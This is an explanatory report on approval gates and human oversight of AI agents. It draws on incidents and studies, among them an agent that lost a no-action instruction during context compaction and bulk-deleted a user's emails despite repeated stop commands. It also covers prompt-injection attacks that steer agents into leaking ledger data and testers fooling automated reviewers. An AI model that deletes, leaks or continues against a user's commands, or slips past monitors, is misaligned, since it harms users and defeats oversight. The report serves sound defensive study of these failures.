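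In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, described what may have been a case of this. Yue had asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and Yue said the agent lost the instruction in the process. It began deleting emails in bulk. A screenshot that Willison (2026) describes shows Yue telling it to stop several times while it carried on, and Yue had to run to the computer that hosted it. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an AI-generated summary, puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

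There was no attacker, and nobody stole any data. The explanation is also Yue's own, and she wasn't sure it was complete. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that before the incident she had deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed one.

OpenClaw had a software gate for commands. Its *Exec approvals* describes optional user approval, and by default the software blocks a command that needs approval if it cannot prompt the user. It is unclear from Yue's published comments whether user approval was switched on.

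*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation with the open model gpt-oss-120b. It ran 100 sessions with a similar instruction and compacted the context once it passed 100,000 tokens. The agent deleted nothing without approval before compaction, but did so in 30 sessions afterwards. The summary had dropped the instruction in 75 sessions, including 28 of those 30. In the 25 sessions where the instruction survived, the agent broke it twice.

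Across a wider set of tests, summaries kept only 17% of such constraints on average. More survived in shorter contexts, about 90% at 10,000 tokens in one setting. A trial on a small inbox could therefore make an instruction look much safer than it is.

Compaction seems to preserve the task better than the rules for doing it. Salle and colleagues gave coding agents three rules against cheating, and the first summary dropped about one of them on average. In real sessions between people and coding agents, summaries lost instructions about how to work, or what not to do, around six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Yet compacting earlier or later barely changed task scores for the two models with million-token windows. A company that checks only whether the copilot finishes its work could easily miss that a summary has dropped the rules.

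Where the rule appears in the context also matters. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave agents rules such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, then asked them to break the rule. Seven models never did so while the rule was in view. After compaction, which replaces earlier context with a summary, they broke it in 30% of runs, ranging from 0% to 59% by model. In a smaller test, compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points when the rule was a user's instruction, but not at all when it was in a system message that the software preserved. Chen used very short summaries, and longer ones kept more rules. Hostile text in the context can also make a summary more likely to omit a rule.

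A company can have its software put the rules back into the context after each compaction. This returned violations to zero in Chen's tests, and keeping constraints in a separate list preserved more than 90% of them in Wang and colleagues' tests. Restating the instruction worked less well in the inbox experiment, where the agent still deleted emails without approval in 13 of 100 sessions, possibly because some summaries had already recast the job as deleting emails. Reinserting rules takes little effort and is worth doing, but the model can still break a rule that is in its context. A software gate sits outside the context, so compaction can't remove it.

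### What vendors have built

Most vendors ask for confirmation before consequential actions, but they disagree about which actions count. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* includes anything that creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes in an outside system. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes settings that range from asking before every read to allowing all supported actions, though not every account gets every setting. Chrome's auto browse feature stops before actions such as finalising a contract, making a payment or sending a mass email, according to Berschadski's *Future Mode Part 2* (2026). Emailing the whole ledger to one address may not trigger this check because it isn't a mass email, although Parker's earlier account of Chrome covers sending messages in general.

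Vendors also differ in how much one click permits. Most of the 15 systems in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) request approval for each command or call. Microsoft shows a risk level for medium- and high-risk actions in Copilot Cowork, and offers a button that approves an action and remembers the choice. This saves clicks, but the approval is less closely tied to a particular recipient and message. OpenAI doesn't offer permanent approval of app actions to members of managed workspaces, which is safer for a finance team.

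Some products let the model decide when to involve a person. In the Cowork side panel of Claude in Chrome, Claude by default checks each action, blocks what it considers unsafe and asks the user when needed. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* advises users to stay close, or consider approving each action manually, when the work involves money or messages sent in their name. Another approach is for an agent to ask when its confidence is low, but this would do little against a convincing injection, because a model that mistakes a planted instruction for the clerk's request may be quite confident.

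Active supervision requires the user to watch the agent work. OpenAI's 2025 agent had a "watch mode" for sensitive sites such as email and banking, which paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the conversation. The software vendor Spur reports that OpenAI replaced that agent with ChatGPT Work in July 2026. Its browser can keep working after the user has closed their computer, and it pauses for sign-ins and confirmations, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. This is more convenient, but nobody may be watching between those pauses. Even a user who is watching couldn't stop every leak, because an image request can send data out before anyone could react.

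An agent can also hand control back to the user for the sensitive step. ChatGPT does this for passwords, which the user types into a form that the model can't read. The password stays out of the context, so the model can't leak it. Chrome's agent may ask the user to complete a payment. The benefit is smaller there because the agent has prepared the page, and a user who presses "pay" without checking the details has done little more than approve the agent's work.

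Some actions can be prohibited outright, so that no reviewer has to decide on them. Claude in Chrome may not make purchases, permanently delete emails or complete instructions from emails and web content, whatever mode the user has chosen. The protection depends on how the vendor enforces the ban. Software can block a purchase button fairly reliably, but the model can refuse instructions from emails only if it recognises them, which is the original problem. OpenAI trained its 2025 agent to refuse high-stakes financial tasks such as account transfers, and it refused them in 89% of tests. A company that never wants its copilot to make transfers should leave out the payment tool.

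### Where to draw the line

The email tool is an obvious place for the gate. If five of the week's 90 invoices had mismatched bank details, the clerk would approve five emails, which takes a few minutes. But the gate would miss data that leaves through a web search, an image address or a currency converter run by a dishonest developer. The software may class all of these as harmless and allow them without asking for approval, as Copilot Cowork did with messages to its own user.

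A gate on every read would catch the theft earlier, when the copilot queries the ledger. But it would also interrupt the clerk 180 times before the first email, once for each of the 90 PDFs and 90 ledger rows. The clerk would then have little reason to use the copilot instead of checking the invoices by hand.

It makes more sense to require approval for actions that could move private data to someone who isn't entitled to it than to divide actions into reads and writes. A web search only reads, but it sends the search terms to an outside company. Saving a note in the ledger is a write, but the data stays in the ledger. The pump company would need approval for every outside message and for any tool call that passes ledger data to another company's server.

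The company can limit read approvals to unusual queries, such as one that returns more than one supplier's row. Chrome similarly asks for approval before its agent visits sites on a fixed list, including banks, but not for each record on the site.

The company should block some channels entirely rather than require approval for each use. Outside images are one example, because a person can't sensibly judge hundreds of image addresses. Chrome lets its model write only known public web addresses. Labels such as those in FIDES could further reduce the number of prompts, since a message that the labels already permit wouldn't need approval.

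### A simple model of what a gate achieves

The probability of a leak can be written as

P = a[(1 − g) + gm]

Here a is the chance that the agent attempts a leak, g is the share of those attempts that trigger a gate, and m is the chance that the reviewer approves a gated attempt. The term 1 − g covers attempts that don't trigger a gate, and gm covers those that the reviewer approves. The formula assumes that an attempt succeeds unless a reviewer stops it.

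With invented values of 5% for a, 90% for g and 30% for m, the probability is 5% × (0.10 + 0.27), or 1.85%. The table shows what happens when the company improves one part at a time:

| Change | a | g | m | Probability of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 5% | 0% | – | 5% |
| Gate with the values above | 5% | 90% | 30% | 1.85% |
| Half as many attempts avoid the gate | 5% | 95% | 30% | 1.68% |
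| Every attempt meets the gate | 5% | 100% | 30% | 1.5% |
| Reviewer approves half as many | 5% | 90% | 15% | 1.18% |
| Agent attempts half as many leaks | 2.5% | 90% | 30% | 0.93% |
| Reviewer never approves a leak | 5% | 90% | 0% | 0.5% |

Halving a always halves the remaining risk, so training and filters remain valuable even with a gate in place. The reviewer matters most in this example, because mistaken approvals account for 73% of that risk. If a very careful reviewer brought m below about 11%, most of the risk would come from attempts that never reached the gate.

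The value of g depends on the attacker as well as the company. A gate might cover 90% of the copilot's outbound actions, but an attacker who knows about it will aim for the other 10%. If only half of the attempts reached the gate, the probability of a leak would rise to 3.25%. Relying on an instruction in the prompt can also lower g. If compaction removed the instruction in half of all sessions, and the agent always obeyed it in the others, g would fall from 90% to 45% and the probability of a leak would rise to about 3.4%.

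The model treats g and m as independent, but a wider gate produces more prompts, which may make the reviewer less careful. Suppose the company widens the gate until it catches 99% of attempts, and the extra prompts raise m from 30% to 40%. The probability of a leak is then 2.03%, slightly higher than with the narrower gate.

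## How well people judge what they are asked to approve

An approval gate stops a leak only if the person at the screen recognises it. At the pump company, that person is a clerk who has a draft email to check, more invoices to process, and probably no experience of an attack. Since 2025, researchers and two large developers have studied how well people make such decisions. In the two studies that tested plainly harmful requests, people approved between 24% and 86% of them. The studies differed in what the screen showed and how much trouble people had reason to expect.

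### Four screens for the same request

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) starts from a case much like the pump company's. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file and then ask to send the file to the auditor. The tool is permitted and the auditor is an approved recipient, so nothing in the request looks wrong unless the reviewer knows what went into the file.

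The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers and gave each of them one of four approval screens:

- The basic prompt had a short description of the next action.
- The detailed prompt added the exact values, such as the file and the recipient.
- The full log added the user's original instructions and every earlier step in time order.
- The consequence screen had the same facts as the full log, but linked the steps that mattered and put their combined effect in a statement above the buttons. In the auditor case, it explained that the attachment came from raw invoice rows.

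Each volunteer made 12 decisions, six on legitimate requests and six on requests that broke the user's instructions, which gave 960 decisions in all.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests blocked | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| Detailed prompt | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
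| Consequence screen | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. It is unclear whether arranging it better also helped. After adjustment, the share of unsafe requests that people approved was 7.9 percentage points lower with the consequence screen than with the full log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The analysis was exploratory, with only 20 people per screen.

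With the consequence screen, people still approved 7 of 40 requests in simple cases, where the request itself revealed the violation, such as by naming a forbidden recipient. They approved 7 of 30 when the violation depended on a link across several steps, the same number as with the full log. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one statement is too short to explain a chain of several files.

At 33 seconds each, reviewing the pump company's five emails would take less than three minutes. Wrongly blocked requests could matter more than the time spent, because real attacks are rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attempted theft and the study's rates carry over. For every 1,000 requests, a reviewer with the consequence screen would have a 76% chance of stopping the theft and would block about 142 legitimate requests. In practice the reviewer would probably block fewer of both, since half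 the requests in the study were harmful and a clerk who almost never sees a harmful one has less reason to be suspicious.

The volunteers also read consequence statements that were always correct, an advantage a real reviewer may not have. In a separate test, the software meant to produce those statements detected 89% of 120 violations, and a reviewer would get no statement about the rest. When attacks were designed to avoid detection, the software caught 75% of multi-step violations, down from 86%.

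### Rules that users write in advance

A company could reduce the number of decisions by having users set rules beforehand. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this in a preregistered study, with the hypotheses and analysis plan filed before data collection. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and spending. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The user's tasks required 11, and the other seven, such as reading recent bank transactions to help with a trip budget, went beyond what the user had asked for.

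In one group, people approved or denied every action. In another, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

| Arrangement | Overreaching actions blocked | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions approved when prompted | Total time |
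|---|---|---|---|---|
| User decides every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 40.3% | 142 seconds |
| Model decides or asks | 53.9% | 10.0 | 46.1% | 120 seconds |
| User's own rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 66.8% | 129 seconds |

After adjustment, the rules blocked 20 percentage points fewer overreaching actions than deciding case by case (95% interval, 8 to 32 points). The gap with the model's review was 14.5 points, but it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules also did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time people spent writing them.

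People mostly put off deciding, choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and then usually said yes. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under the rules, people approved 133 at the prompt and 15 ran automatically. Every action that read private information was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them all without affecting the assigned tasks, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. When the assistant asked to read bank transactions, 15 of the 23 people who got the prompt agreed.

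It isn't clear why people with rules approved more. They saw prompts only for the kinds of action they had marked "ask", so they judged a slightly different set of actions from the other groups. Yan also added participants to the rules group after the random assignment had ended, although the result was similar without them. The study involved no attacker and no real money or data, and approving a lounge pass is a much milder mistake than leaking a ledger.

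In the group with the model's review, users were clearly the weak point. The model referred all seven overreaching actions to them, along with three required ones, and they approved nearly half of the overreach. Blocking everything the model referred would have stopped all seven, but also the three required actions. This result comes from a single set of 18 decisions by one model, so it is little evidence of how often such a model would be right elsewhere.

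People in all three groups felt well in control. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) similarly reports, from interviews with 12 people about their everyday use of AI, that oversight often lapsed without the user noticing. A clerk's confidence is therefore poor evidence that the approval step is working.

### Watching an agent at work

Some products rely on the user to watch the agent and step in. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with websites that used manipulative design, such as pre-ticked boxes for sharing personal data. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised eight others by watching recordings of OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator. They could stop the task or let the recording continue, which counted as approval.

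Supervision seemed to make people less likely to fall for the manipulation. Tang and colleagues report an improvement in 14 of 16 tasks, but their results table shows an improvement in 10, no change in four and a decline in two. Each condition had about 11 people per task, so some of those changes amount to one or two people.

The improvement also owes a lot to the agent. Operator had avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations by itself in an earlier test, and in the other five it had stopped to ask the user. Those five show best what the person contributed:

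| Manipulation | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Settings chosen in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded questions | 46% | 82% |
| Pressure to disclose information | 25% | 50% |
| Important information disguised | 20% | 33% |
| Registration made to look compulsory | 40% | 25% |

People often avoided a manipulation they hadn't noticed because they stopped the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. Doing the same would help the clerk, since an email to a stranger is unexpected however well the attacker has disguised the reason for it.

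Supervision also had drawbacks. People tended to follow the agent's path and overlook the rest of the page. One participant said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Eight participants described switching back and forth between the agent's written plan and its actions, and often missing some of the actions. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

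Hostile content can mislead the reviewer as well as the agent. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested 303 people, and only 8.6% noticed when this happened.

### What happens when the prompts keep coming

Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's scrutiny as requests for approval accumulate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest test of it, in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

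The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, the testers who had already clicked through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start. The early figure is more worrying, because fatigue can hardly explain why five in six people approved a dangerous command near the start.

Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did much better even with the basic prompt, rejecting 45% of unsafe requests. Their only job was to judge requests, half of which were unsafe. Anthropic's testers were trying to do coding work and met one bad command among many ordinary ones, without knowing that anyone was testing their approvals. An office clerk's situation is closer to that of Anthropic's testers, although the testers had less to lose because they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects.

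The difference is large enough to determine whether a gate helps much. With the other invented values from the formula for a leak's probability, the chance of a leak is 5% without a gate, 4.4% with a reviewer who approves 86% of gated attempts, and 1.6% with a reviewer who approves 24%.

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave an earlier figure of 93%. Most requests are harmless and should be approved, so these rates alone can't show that people click without looking, though they are often quoted as proof of it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer for its coding agent Codex approves about 99% of the actions referred to it, a rate that can't be explained by human fatigue. A better clue is that Claude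 Code's users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they evidently do push back when the question is whether it has understood the job.

Many users avoid approval prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point turned permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. OpenAI found that a sizeable minority of its own staff who use Codex had allowed every command beginning with "python", and such commands can do almost anything a program can do.

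The consequences turn up in public complaints. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 reports of AI agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and mostly concern coding agents. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, actions had gone through on automatic approval, so nobody looked at the request at all. In 31, somebody did get a prompt, but it was uninformative. It might contain a long command that was hard to interpret, or the name of a setup script with no sign of what the script would do. (The two counts add up to more than 105 because at least six reports involved both.)

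These reports can't give a failure rate, because people post about the command that wiped a drive but not the one they stopped in time, and there is no count of the actions users approved without incident. The reports do show that in a typical failure of review the reviewer has left, and a better approval screen can't fix that. The model or the agent's software was also at fault in many of the reports, and the software's safeguards contributed to 218 of them.

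### When asking more often makes a gate less safe

If attention runs out, each unnecessary request uses up some that a dangerous one will need. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turns this into a model. An AI scores each proposed action for risk, and the software sends everything above a threshold to a person. The reviewer's reliability then depends on how many requests they have already handled:

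r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Here r is the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action, n is the action's place in the queue, and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests, 60% of those at the 45th, and 20% of those from the 65th onwards.

Turan applied this to 125 coding actions, of which 83 were dangerous enough to need a person's approval or a block. A dangerous action could get through if the software ran it without asking, or if the software asked a reviewer who was by then too tired to catch it. Lowering the threshold for asking reduces the first kind of miss but increases the second, so the safest setting lies between the extremes.

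| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to refer | Danger that gets through at that share | Danger that gets through if the software refers everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

No human reviewers took part. The result depends on the shape of the decline, which Turan chose. If the reviewer never tired, referring everything would be safest. In the model, the reviewer also takes no breaks, and glancing at a harmless file is as tiring as deciding on a payment. The actions were deliberately hard to judge, which is why so many dangerous ones get through in every row.

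Anthropic's testers give some support to Turan's decline in reviewer accuracy, but none to its starting point, a fresh reviewer who never makes a mistake. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved a quarter or more of the unsafe requests in a session of only 12 decisions. With a more realistic starting point, more unsafe requests would be approved at every setting.

In the model, approving the pump company's five emails a week would not tire any of the three reviewers. A gate on every read, however, would produce 180 prompts, and by the end of them even the reviewer with a capacity of 50 would catch only one dangerous request in five.

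Deciding what counts as risky is also hard. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in the role of three different reviewers. It labelled 87 safe as the pragmatic reviewer and 45 as the cautious one. Human reviewers might disagree less or more, but the company will need to write down what its clerks should refuse instead of leaving each of them to guess.

### Is a human reviewer enough?

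AI Now, a research institute, took the strictest position in 2026. Its researchers Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf showed that coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI could be turned against a user who had asked them to check untrusted code for security problems. AI Now argues that developers can't fix this in the model, because models don't reliably separate data from instructions, and that "human oversight is not enough" to compensate. It says people who work fast or under time pressure tend to trust the machine and tire of its prompts, so they can't intervene meaningfully. It advises against using agents in sensitive settings, such as cyber defence and critical infrastructure, and against any agent that reads untrusted data while it has access to security-critical systems. The second recommendation would probably rule out a copilot that reads suppliers' invoices and can query the ledger.

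Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, agree with much of the diagnosis. They add that long use of automated systems weakens the skills reviewers need, so a clerk who has let a copilot check invoices for two years may no longer be good at spotting an unusual one. But they conclude that developers and employers should design the work around the reviewer's limits. Their suggestions include grouping related actions into one review, requiring sign-off only for decisions that need a person, enforcing breaks, and ensuring that whoever approves an action doesn't benefit if it goes through.

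Others want fewer and better-explained requests for similar reasons. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends making important actions easier to review without constantly interrupting the user. Li and colleagues found that an effective warning interrupts the user's work and takes little effort to check. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user has reviewed them together. It asks in advance only about access that can't be undone, such as reading a password. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions.

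There is better evidence that people make better decisions when requests are explained than when they are asked less often. Unsafe approvals fell by more than half between Hossain and colleagues' basic prompt and their consequence screen. The case for asking less often rests on Turan's assumptions and on a decline within Anthropic's sessions that may have another cause. Yan's results point the other way, since the people who got the fewest prompts about overreach approved the largest share of them. Those prompts were no better explained, and the comparison wasn't clean, so the finding doesn't refute the idea that fewer requests can help. But it suggests that a company can't expect better decisions merely from asking less.

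A third position is to have a model do most of the reviewing. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved most of the dangerous commands, while the company's automated check blocked 89% of them. In OpenAI's illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times, and automated review did so three times. Anthropic made its automated check the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other apps.

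OpenAI and Anthropic both sell the products that do well in these comparisons, and both warn about their limits. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead its reviewer, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect such a system to give guarantees. Anthropic's check missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data in an earlier test. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, often because the check treated an earlier remark as permission. Anthropic says the check does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, but its own experiment leaves some doubt about how carefully people review.

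People and software can also divide the work of reviewing. Hossain and colleagues tested software without human reviewers, having it block every violation it detected and every case it couldn't assess. This cut successful attacks on one agent from 52 to 6 out of 120, while the number of legitimate tasks the agent completed fell from 104 to 100. They suggest letting the software handle clear violations and sending a person only the uncertain cases, with a note of what evidence is missing.

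AI Now is right that a person can't be the only barrier between a misled copilot and 4,000 suppliers' bank details, since even the best screen let through 24% of unsafe requests. But its claim that tired reviewers can't intervene meaningfully applies best to someone facing dozens of prompts an hour. A clerk who gets five a week, each clearly showing the recipient and the records, is in a much better position. Catching even half of the attempts that get past the other defences would be worth three minutes of the clerk's time.

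The timing of confirmation also has to suit the action. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) calls confirmation at the end of a task the dominant practice among agents, but by then an email has already been sent. The pump company's software could hold the five drafts until the copilot has finished. The clerk could then review them side by side, and one that goes to an unknown address or carries an attachment should stand out. More experienced users already seem to move towards this kind of supervision. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that they approve fewer individual steps than newer users but interrupt more often.

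The company can also test how vigilant the clerk is. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors among the requests and counting how many the reviewer catches. One fake request a week would give about 50 results in a year, enough to measure a 25% miss rate to within about 12 percentage points. It would also make one request in six bad, which may keep the clerk more alert than a year with no bad requests. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to judge staff instead of to fix the approval process.
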